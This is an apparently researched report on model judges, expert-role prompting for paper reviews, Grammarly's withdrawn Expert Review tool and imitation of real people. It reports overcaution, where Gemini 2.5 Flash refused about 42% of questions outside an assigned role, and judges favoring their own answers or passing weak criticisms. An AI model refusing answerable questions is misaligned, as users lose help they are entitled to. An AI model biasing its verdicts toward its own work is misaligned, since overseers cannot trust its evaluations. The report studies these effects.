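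Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce self-preference on 200 of the questions, where it averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Familiar wording may be part of the cause. Ansari and colleagues report that Wataoka and colleagues found model judges more generous than people toward text that is predictable to the judge, as a model's own writing usually is. Self-preference could also arise because a model relies on the same beliefs when it writes and when it judges. A model that is wrong about a drug will put the mistake in its answer and then approve the answer for containing it. Doctors have not finished their own review of the answers, so it isn't yet clear whose ranking is closer to a specialist's.

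Some apparent self-preference is poor judgment. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may pick its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right. To allow for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of similar ability as a baseline. On one set of mathematics problems, the baseline reduced the measured self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B from 54.1% to 20.0% and that of Llama-3.2 3B from 30.6% to −5.1%. On a broader multiple-choice test, most of the 11 models still favored themselves.

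Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. The size of the bias depends on the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges of short stories favored their own model family only slightly.

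The standard remedy for models favoring their own answers is to use a judge from a different company. A different model from the same company is probably not enough. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, models ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models from other families did. If each model had favored only its own answer, including the other answer from its family would have roughly halved the effect.

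### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An imperfect judge can still give a good estimate of an average if its error rates have been measured. When Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviews, they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms made the same point. They first tested it on 164 pairs that people had labeled. It recognized 87.1% of the pairs that matched (its *sensitivity*) and 96.8% of the pairs that didn't (its *specificity*).

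Suppose this judge reports that 5% of a new set of pairs match. Some of these are real matches, and others are pairs that it matched by mistake. If θ is the true share of matches, then

reported share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to give the true share:

θ = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

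θ = (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) ≈ 0.021

So only about 2.1% of the pairs really match. In 1,000 pairs, the judge would find 19 of the roughly 21 real matches and wrongly report matches in 31 of the other 979 pairs. More than half of its reported matches would be wrong, even though it makes a mistake on only 3.2% of the pairs that don't match.

The correction greatly changes one of Kim and colleagues' results. They report that criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in 21% of pairs and those from two humans in about 3%. The correction formula implies that GPT-5.4's uncorrected match rates were about 21% and 6%. Without the correction, AI reviewers would have seemed to repeat each other three or four times as often as humans do, instead of six or seven times.

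But the corrected figure depends on how accurately the model's error rate was measured. The percentages imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs in the test. With only one wrong match, the formula would correct a reported share of 5% to 4.6%, and with five it would give a share slightly below zero, which is impossible. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their margins of error, which is partly why the margins are so wide. They estimate the overlap between an AI and a human reviewer at 5.1%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 9.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends always publishing such a range and describes how to choose examples for people to label so that the range is narrower.

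*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. For a judge that guesses at random, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The measured error rates must also hold for the new material, and they may not if it is harder or comes from a different model.

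The same paper considers a method that starts from the human labels instead. Suppose people find that 30% of 200 criticisms are wrong, while the judge rejects 40% of those 200 and 44% of the whole collection. The method adds to the 30% whatever fraction of the 4-point difference makes the estimate most precise. Both methods correct only the average, so an author can't use them to find out which of the judge's verdicts on a particular review are wrong.

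### Judging reviews with PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues also used model judges to avoid repeating the expert ratings for each new model. On their benchmark, PeerReview Bench, a judge applies the same three tests of correctness, significance and evidence to each AI criticism. Precision is the share of AI criticisms that pass all three. Recall is the share of the best human criticisms that the AI reviewer also made, counting as best those that two scientists had both passed on all three tests.

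Before building the benchmark, they compared three models with the scientists on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with each other:

| Question | Agreement between two scientists | Agreement between Claude Opus 4.7 and scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 56.7% |
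| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the scientists called most of these criticisms correct. A judge that called every one correct would have agreed with a scientist about 89% of the time, and one that always answered "enough evidence" would have matched the scientists about 93% of the time.

A judge can therefore reach a normal level of agreement and still be much too lenient. This seems to have happened on the benchmark, where the judge passed far more of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests than scientists did. Kim and colleagues say that one of their judge's failings is being too lenient toward technically detailed criticisms. GPT-5.4's precision of 94% may be an overestimate for the same reason.

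The scientists often disagreed with each other about how significant a criticism was, so a judge's rate of agreement with them can understate its accuracy. Suppose each criticism has a true level of significance, and each scientist identifies it 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two wrong levels at random. Two scientists would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of criticisms, about the rate Kim and colleagues found. A perfect judge would agree with a scientist only 75% of the time, and a judge that agreed 57% of the time would be right about 71% of the time, nearly as often as a scientist.

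But this assumes that each criticism has a true level of significance. If significance is partly a matter of taste, Claude's 56.7% shows only that its taste matches a scientist's about as well as another scientist's would. That makes Claude a reasonable substitute for one more opinion, but it doesn't show that authors should spend their time on the criticisms Claude prefers.

Mistakes on single criticisms may matter less when the goal is to compare whole systems. *PRISM* (2026), another benchmark for AI reviewers, found that its model judge agreed well with experts on factual questions, such as which aspect of a paper a comment was about, and disagreed mostly about novelty, severity and how constructive a comment was. The researchers examined 370 disagreements and found that replacing the judge's labels with the experts' did not change the main comparisons between systems. Three model judges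 from different companies also ranked five review systems in similar orders by how many faults they found.

### Comparing public review services

Kim and colleagues used PeerReview Bench to compare three review services that anyone can use. One of them, CMU Paper Reviewer, is their own.

| Service and model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (model not given) | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 11.1 |
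| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9% | 18.6 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7, up to 5 criticisms | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 4.7 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4, up to 5 criticisms | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4, up to 15 criticisms | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 7.4 |

The second and third rows use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the service. OpenAIReview made about four times as many criticisms but covered only slightly more of those made by human reviewers. Even so, the judge rated roughly 11 of OpenAIReview's 19 criticisms per paper as correct, significant and well supported, compared with about 7 for the best version of CMU Paper Reviewer.

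The comparison also favors CMU Paper Reviewer, whose team built the judge. The judge checks for evidence, and CMU Paper Reviewer grew out of the system in the expert study, which told models to support each criticism with quotations. OpenAIReview is built to find errors, and it did well on planted ones. An author who wants a short list would probably still choose CMU Paper Reviewer, but the ranking could change with a judge that neither team built.

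### Questions with known answers

On questions that people find hard, agreement with people is a poor measure of a model's judgment, and a better test is to have the model mark answers known to be right or wrong. *IA como juez* (Blanco, 2026) describes a small experiment from October in which ten models marked answers that a computer program had already checked. The models called wrong answers correct in 160 of 400 verdicts (40%). Only GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini favored their own errors, approving 42% and 38% of them, while other judges approved 12%. The most important factor was whether the judge could solve the problem itself.

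This is a serious limitation when a judge grades work by a stronger model. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Model A is right 90% of the time and model B 95% of the time. The judge will approve

- 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 85.0% of A's answers, and
- 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 87.5% of B's.

B still comes out ahead, but its lead in approval rate is only half its real lead. Suppose A's mistakes are more persuasive, so that the judge approves 80% of them instead of 40%. A's approval rate then rises to 89.0% and overtakes B's, although B makes half as many mistakes. As models improve, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the hardest to notice, so a judge's error rates on older models' work will understate its error rates on newer models' work.

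A weaker judge can still be useful if checking is easier than solving, as with the logic puzzles that models corrected well, or if it is given the right answer. Most criticisms of a new paper have no such answer to check against, so judging whether one is right takes the same knowledge of the subject that the AI reviewer needed to make it.

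## Telling a model to act as an expert

People who want better criticism from a model often start by giving it an expert role, such as "senior statistician". In tests on questions with known answers, expert roles have mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, while making the answers sound more expert. The few studies that have tested roles on criticism itself suggest that a role affects a review's score, emphasis and style more than the number of faults the model finds.

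An expert role adds no information about the work or the subject, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. It might still affect which knowledge the model uses. Models learn from textbooks and from confused forum posts, and the word "statistician" could steer a model toward the textbooks. A role could also change what the model focuses on, how strict it is and how its comments sound. It helps the author if the model points out a small sample it would otherwise have ignored, but a more confident tone can make a mistaken criticism harder to dismiss.

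### Questions with known answers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested giving the model a role in their guides for users. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested this advice on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. The models answered with no added role, as a "world-class expert" in one of eight fields, or as someone with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a four-year-old. Each model answered every question 25 times per role.

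On the science questions, no expert role significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the role matched the subject. On MMLU-Pro, five expert roles raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 percentage points (plausible range 3.3 to 14.8). No expert role significantly helped the other five models, and accuracy dropped significantly in nine comparisons.

Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" raised its accuracy by 9.8 points, the only significant gain on the science questions. This result is probably due to luck, since a few of the dozens of comparisons will look significant by chance.

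Ignorant roles had clearer effects. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions, and the four-year-old role also lowered GPT-4o's. It makes sense that ignorance is easier to produce than expertise, since a model can hold back what it knows but playing a role doesn't give it new knowledge. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of an expert role, though, because the standard instructions for the science test already called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

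A role from the wrong field can stop a model from answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused in about 42% of attempts when its role didn't fit the question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A model told to act as a statistician might similarly pass over a faulty chemical argument that it would otherwise have caught.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) had already reached much the same conclusion in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no overall improvement. Accuracy rose when they picked the best role for each question afterwards, but luck alone could produce that. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly whatever its role, at least one of 162 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. Methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better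 than choosing at random.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details in a role could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, and the researchers' remedies worked only for the largest, most capable models. Lennart Meincke, who worked on *Playing Pretend*, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that roles matter less now than people assumed when language models first appeared.

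### Better style, worse answers

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that the same role can improve one kind of answer and worsen another. They tested six open-weight models, most of them small. In their main comparison on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

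On open-ended chatbot questions, which a model judge scored out of 10, long roles raised scores for extracting information from a text by 0.65 and for science explanations by 0.60. They lowered scores for coding by 0.65. Two of the paper's examples show the contrast:

- Without a role, a model correctly answered that two dice total at least 3 with a probability of 35/36. With a mathematics role, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.
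- Without a role, a model wrote a plain email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. With a writing role, it added a subject line and listed three things to comment on, and its score rose from 7 to 9.

The better email required only a clearer idea of what a good email looks like, not extra knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that giving a model a role strengthens the style and formatting habits it learned when developers trained it to follow instructions, and that this interferes with recalling facts it learned earlier.

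Answer format could also explain some of the lost accuracy. With expert roles, Llama 3.1 8B's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. The model may have stopped giving answers in a form the scoring software could read. A loss of subject knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop, because guessing among four options would score about 25%.

Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, which is unrelated to the AI-reviewer benchmark of the same name. A model answers practice questions with and without a role and judges which answer is better. It then learns to write in the role's style only on the kinds of question where the role helped. With Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average chatbot score from 7.56 to 7.76 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 71.7%. The gains are modest, and the researchers have not tested the method on large models.

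### Do these results apply to criticism?

A multiple-choice question specifies what a model must decide, while a reviewer must first work out what to look at. A role that shifts a model's attention could therefore improve its reviews even if it doesn't raise its exam scores. But once the model has picked something to criticise, it needs the same knowledge to get the criticism right as it would to answer an exam question.

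Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, come closer to this situation by using 1,140 open questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs. GPT-4o mini answered them and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5. A simple expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More detailed roles, chosen to suit each question, raised depth to 3.92 but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to about 4.0.

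These detailed roles helped slightly when the user wanted advice and hurt when the user wanted an explanation. This is mildly encouraging for reviews, which are mostly advice. But the answers were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms, which a model judge may mistake for expertise.

Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, looked at reviews themselves. Gemma3-27B reviewed 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, once with ordinary instructions and once with an "expert" prompt. The researchers then had a model classify every criticism and question:

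| Measure | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms about ideas, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Depth of argument behind a criticism (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that suggest an improvement | 44% | 36% | 31% |

On the depth scale, 1 is a bare claim, 2 adds evidence and 3 also explains why the evidence supports the claim. The expert prompt made the model's average criticism look much more thoroughly argued than a human reviewer's. It closed less than half of the gap with human reviewers in attention to larger issues. It also made the model's questions less useful for revision, and so less like those human reviewers ask.

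The expert prompt also seems to have shortened the lists of criticisms, to an average of 7.6 per paper. The ordinary prompt averaged 13.5 across the whole conference, and human reviews averaged 6.9 each. Fewer, better-explained criticisms could be an improvement, but Yang and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct. The depth scores are also rough, since Gemma's judgments of whether a criticism included reasoning matched a person's only 65% of the time in a sample.

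The study also doesn't test the expert role by itself. The expert prompt told the model to emphasize things such as alternative explanations, robustness and whether the evidence matched the claims. Those instructions could have produced the changes on their own.

### Separating the role from the task

Suppose a paper describes a trial of a memory-training app. The 60 participants chose whether to use the app, and the researchers left out 14 who quit. They used six measures of memory but reported only the one that improved.

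A reviewer should object to all three decisions. People who chose the app may have been more motivated, and those who quit may have been the ones it didn't help. If the app does nothing and the six measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement or decline at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

An author could ask for a review of this methods section in three ways:

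- **Role alone:** "You are a senior statistician. Review this methods section."
- **Role with a checklist:** "You are a senior statistician. Review this methods section. Check how people entered each group, how the researchers handled dropouts and how many outcomes they measured."
- **Checklist alone:** "Review this methods section. Check how people entered each group, how the researchers handled dropouts and how many outcomes they measured."

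To isolate the role, compare the role with a checklist against the checklist alone, because they differ only in the sentence about the statistician. Comparing the role alone with the checklist alone changes two things at once. Adding a plain request, with neither role nor checklist, also shows what the role does by itself. Here are invented results for 100 sections with these three faults:

| Instruction | Faults found |
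|---|---|
| Plain request | 40% |
| Role alone | 50% |
| Checklist alone | 70% |
| Role with a checklist | 71% |

Telling the model to act as a statistician adds 10 points to the plain request but only 1 point once the prompt includes the checklist. The role helps on its own because the word "statistician" leads the model to check some of the same things. The full prompt, which has both, scores 31 points higher than the plain request, so someone who tested only those two prompts might wrongly credit the role. A role like this works as a vague checklist, which may still help an author who doesn't know what to ask for.

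Real prompts often combine an expert role with task instructions. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares a short request to find security flaws in code with a longer prompt that begins "You are a world-class security researcher". The longer prompt also includes a table of about 27 kinds of vulnerability, a severity scale and advice on avoiding false alarms. This is a reasonable way to compare two complete prompts, but it can't show what the opening sentence contributes. Task instructions can matter, since Alharbi nearly doubled the detection of planted errors with one sentence about what to compare.

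### Single reviewers with a role

In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three older models review machine-learning papers with and without an assigned role. The roles changed the scores in ways that an author could not easily predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 8 about 58% more often as a PhD student than with no role, and about 54% more often as a professor. GPT-4o scored papers most generously as an industry expert. It also wrote more about scalability and real-world use in that role, which seems to have changed the focus of its reviews too. *PeerCheck* did not test whether the roles made the criticisms more accurate.

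Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, compared reviewers' verdicts on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions with the conference's decisions. All the reviewers used the model gpt-oss-120b. Another model compared pairs of reviews, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

| Reviewer | Correct accept-or-reject verdicts | Rating of the review's text |
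|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70.6% | 1136 |
| Theorist | 71.9% | 1463 |
| Teacher, focused on clarity | 70.3% | 1256 |
| Empiricist, focused on experiments | 67.6% | 1558 |
| Critical | 53.6% | 423 |
| Permissive | 46.8% | 880 |

The empiricist's reviews had the highest rating. Their 422-point lead over the neutral reviewer's implies that the judge would prefer them about 92% of the time. But the empiricist's verdicts were slightly less accurate than the neutral reviewer's. Verdicts are a poor measure of whether criticisms are right, but this result is still a reason not to choose a role because its reviews read well.

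Telling a reviewer to be critical or permissive can change its verdicts a lot. Rejecting every paper in the set would have been right about 55% of the time and accepting every paper about 45%, so neither the critical nor the permissive reviewer did much better than giving every paper the same verdict.

### Panels of roles

A panel might do better than one reviewer because each role looks for something different. When Sahu and colleagues had a model combine the reviews from all their roles, its verdicts were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a simple majority vote. But they did not test a panel of the same size with neutral reviewers only, so these results don't show whether the different roles helped. Combining several attempts often beats one anyway, as with majority voting on mathematics problems, and the model that combined the reviews also checked their claims against the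 paper.

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewers with and without assigned roles, although they reviewed answers to test questions instead of papers. One model answered each question, others reviewed the answer independently, and another combined the reviews and could ask for a revision. Giving the reviewers contrasting roles, such as conservative and aggressive, lowered accuracy for all five models on graduate-level science (by 2.5 points on average) and on school mathematics (by 1.7). On MMLU, three models improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

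Wang and colleagues found that reviewers given an aggressive role often criticised correct answers, which led to needless changes. They also suggest that the reviewers already varied enough without roles, because a model's output differs from one run to the next. But the roles changed the reviewers' temperament more than their expertise, so a panel of specialists could do better.

The closest test of such a panel is by Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They took six real proposals to EPSRC, a British research funder, and planted 42 kinds of flaw, including inflated budgets, missing staff and unrealistic timetables. A small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, reviewed the proposals in three ways:

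| System | Detection score (0–1) | Consistency of scores (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| One review, no role | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Panel of five roles | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Separate reviews of related sections, no roles | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The panel included a cost analyst, an ethics assessor and a methodological sceptic. Each used the same basic instructions as the single reviewer, plus a description of its role and priorities. The panel members then ranked each other's reviews, and a chair wrote the final one. The panel used more computation than one ordinary review but found no more flaws. Dividing up the proposal helped considerably.

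The chair may have dropped some good criticisms that the other roles raised. For two of the proposals, 22% of the claims in the panel's final reviews were negative, compared with 42% in the single reviewer's. A larger model might also make better use of a panel, and six proposals from one university are a narrow sample.

*InnoEval* (2026) reports the opposite result for research ideas, where adding more roles consistently improved the evaluation. But its system also hid some search results from each role, depending on how much that role was supposed to know. The reviewers therefore differed in the information they had as well as in their roles, and the different information alone could have made their reviews more varied.

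### When a role is useful

Roles can be a convenient way to divide work. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* describes an earlier system with a "guardian" for technical soundness, a "synthesizer" for related work and an "innovator" for future impact. Each role covers a question that one general reviewer might neglect. The AAAI-26 system similarly divided the work by topic into five passes, and it found many more planted errors than a single prompt did. Developers can assign these questions without inventing characters, and Thorne and colleagues' results suggest that narrowing each task matters more than the character does. Five roles on one model also share that model's weaknesses. This is a serious limit, because even models from different companies tend to repeat each other's criticisms.

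Tone is a better reason to use a role. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* notes that a compliance officer and a sales executive will describe the same matter differently and point out different risks. A nervous student may learn more from a patient tutor than from a blunt editor, even if both make the same criticisms. An author can also ask for the tone directly, without presenting the model as an authority, for example by telling it to explain each problem to a first-year student.

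Giving the model information about the work usually improves a review's accuracy more than telling it to act as an expert. For example, an author in particle physics could write in the prompt that experiments at CERN don't normally release their internal simulation details. "You are a particle physicist" might lead the model to apply that custom, but only if it has already learned it.

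## Feedback in the name of a real person

A writer can also ask a model to edit a draft the way a particular person, such as Stephen King, would. Models can imitate a well-known writer closely enough to fool many readers, but there is little evidence that they can predict what that writer would say about someone else's draft. Grammarly sold this kind of feedback for about seven months, then withdrew it in March 2026 amid complaints from people it had named.

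### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly is a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users. In August 2025 the company added a tool called Expert Review, which gave feedback in the names of real experts, to its $12-a-month paid version. The experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and many technology journalists. The company, which renamed itself Superhuman that October, did not ask them for permission or tell them that it was using their names.

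One of them, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, describes in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) what users saw. The tool first displayed messages that it was "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". It then displayed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a summary of her career. Short comments such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront" appeared beside passages of the draft under an expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by that expert, and a button pasted example text into the draft.

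Accounts differ on how easy the tool's disclaimer was to see. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, found it a few hundred words down a support page. It said references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes a nearly identical disclaimer that refers to "this product". Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, says the tool showed a disclosure at the top and bottom of its panel.

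The tool attracted little attention until March 6, 2026, when Stevie Bonifield reported in The Verge that it was giving advice under the names of The Verge's own staff and other journalists. Casey Newton, a former Verge editor who was among those named, tested it for his newsletter three days later. Superhuman told him that experts could now opt out by email. The opt-out was of limited use because the company had not published a list of the people it was naming.

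Angwin sued on March 11, and Superhuman withdrew the tool at about the same time. In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, interviewer Nilay Patel told Mehrotra that the company had acted only after the lawsuit. Mehrotra replied that it had announced the withdrawal "well before" then. Angwin writes in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026) that both happened on the same day.

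### The lawsuit

Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without their consent, which she believes is at least hundreds of people. She relies on California and New York laws against using a person's name commercially without permission. She asks for damages, the profits Superhuman made from the names, and a court order against further violations. Her complaint puts the amount at stake above $5 million, but this is a rough guide at best because $5 million is the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court.

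Mehrotra's main defense is that the company credited people for their work and did not impersonate them. People who publish online generally want others to use their work, link to it and name its author, and Mehrotra argues that Expert Review did this. However, *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes the right of publicity from copyright. The right of publicity concerns the use of someone's identity rather than the copying of their work. Superhuman could therefore have been free to use Angwin's articles and still have needed her permission to put her name on a product.

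When Patel raised this distinction, Mehrotra left the legal arguments to the court but said that the tool had used names only to credit sources. The company says it will fight the case. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York and showed no news coverage since the filing. There appears to have been no reported ruling or settlement since then.

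### Consent, false impressions and bad advice

Critics of Expert Review complained that it used people's names without consent, implied that they were involved, and attributed advice to them that they would never give. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If Angwin had signed a contract, the comments under her name would have been no better. A large warning on every comment would have made the tool less misleading, but it would still have used her name without permission. And a model that imitated her perfectly could have misled users even more effectively.

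Newton admits that ordinary chatbots are not very different on consent. Anyone can ask one to edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would", and it will do so without his permission or a disclaimer. He still considers Expert Review worse, because Grammarly turned this ability into a product and charged for it. The tool also picked the experts itself, and users could only adjust its choice by clicking on topics.

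Mehrotra instead prefers a store where experts build their own AI assistants and share the revenue. This would settle the question of consent. It could also improve the advice if the experts explained how they edit.

The impression that the named people were involved came mostly from the design. Angwin writes that the suggestions appeared in bubbles like a colleague's comments in Word or Google Docs, and Patel says there were check marks next to the names. In *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, Asaf quotes Kaag, who works on Rebind, a reading service built on commissioned commentary. Kaag dismisses the wording "inspired by" as "garbage" and says that Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback seem more credible.

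On the other hand, "applying ideas from" is not a claim that the person read the draft. The experts also included the astronomer Carl Sagan and the writer bell hooks, who are both dead, so some users must have realized that the comments were simulated, though it is unknown how many.

The people named were scathing about the advice. Patel read out a suggestion made under his name to add "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline, and said he had never told anyone anything like that in over 15 years as an editor. Angwin complained in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits attributed to her made sentences worse and more complex.

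These reactions are not a fair sample, because the critics were angry about the use of their names and had a strong incentive to pick the worst examples. But Mehrotra did not defend the advice. He called Expert Review "not a good feature", for users as well as experts, and agreed with Patel about why it failed.

### Expert Review as a way of reviewing

Superhuman said the experts were chosen because their published works were "publicly available and widely cited". Mehrotra told Patel that the names came from the popular language models. He compared the process to giving a chatbot a piece of writing, asking it whose comments would be most useful, and having it base feedback on those people's most interesting works.

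Giving feedback in a real person's name involves choosing the person and something they wrote, then turning it into advice about a different text. The Verge found that some of Grammarly's descriptions of experts gave outdated job titles. Its *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026) reports that links to sources were often broken or led somewhere else. eWEEK's *Grammarly's AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent* adds that some links went to archived copies, spam or pages that didn't match the suggestion. As a result, users often couldn't find out what a comment was based on.

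Even with working links, the harder problem of turning a published work into advice would have remained. Newton gave the tool a colleague's draft about a protest at OpenAI. It used the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, to suggest opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". It explained that Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* draws readers in with vivid details.

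Even if that description of the book is accurate, it shows that Carreyrou likes vivid details in a book he spent years researching, not that he would want them at the top of this column. He would presumably object to the chalk dust if the reporter hadn't seen any. Newton thought sensory detail was a good thing to suggest in general, but saw no reason to put Carreyrou's name on such bland advice.

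Angwin found a worse example beside an article about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook. The tool offered a new opening, under Angwin's name, about an invented patient. She was "Laura, a patient searching for relief from a chronic condition", who books an appointment online and unknowingly reveals her medical details. A careful writer might have treated the passage as a template and looked for a real patient, but the tool's button pasted it into the article unchanged.

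Some of the other comments could have been useful. For example, "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront" is probably good advice for an investigative article whose data came from volunteers. Attaching Angwin's name to the comment doesn't change whether it is right. Her name would be evidence in its favor only if she had made the comment, or if the model were known to predict her opinions well.

### The Dennett experiment

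Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested how well a model could imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who cooperated with the experiment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on his works. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. The researchers used the model's answers without selecting the good ones, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

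The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to score about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to pick out a human philosopher's answer, did little better than chance.

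An error rate of 49% makes the imitation sound slightly better than it was, because the model had four chances to fool the experts on each question. Their wrong choices were spread over four answers, or about 12% each, so they picked Dennett's answer roughly four times as often as the average answer from the model. If that ratio held when they had to choose between Dennett's answer and just one of the model's, they would be right about 80% of the time:

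51 / (51 + 12.25) ≈ 0.81

This is still impressive for GPT-3, which is now very old, and newer models could well fool more people. But the experts saw only single answers, and Schwitzgebel had no doubt that they would have quickly recognized the model if they could have questioned it at length.

The participants also rated each answer on a five-point scale, from "not at all like" to "exactly like" what Dennett might say (or, for the ordinary participants, what a human philosopher might say). But these ratings measure how much readers thought an answer resembled Dennett's, not whether he would have agreed with it. An answer about free will could use Dennett's favorite examples and turns of phrase and still reach a conclusion he spent his career attacking. A reader who knew his books well might catch that, but the blog readers and ordinary participants would have been less likely to.

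### Digital twins

Researchers have tested agreement more directly with digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that developers build a twin from one person's real answers and then ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers can compare the twin's answers with what the person said, whereas readers in the Dennett study had to judge whether an answer sounded right.

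*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a much-used dataset for this purpose. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices. Across 17 tasks, the twins' answers were 71.7% accurate. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because people also change their own answers when asked the same question again. People's own consistency works out at about 82%, and the twins' accuracy was 87.7% of that.

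A twin can get part of that score without any knowledge of the person, so the score is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it sounds. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with simpler predictions. It measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that predicts 5 when the person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.83.

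| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's full set of earlier answers | 0.748 |
| Demographic facts about the person | 0.746 |
| Random guessing | 0.629 |

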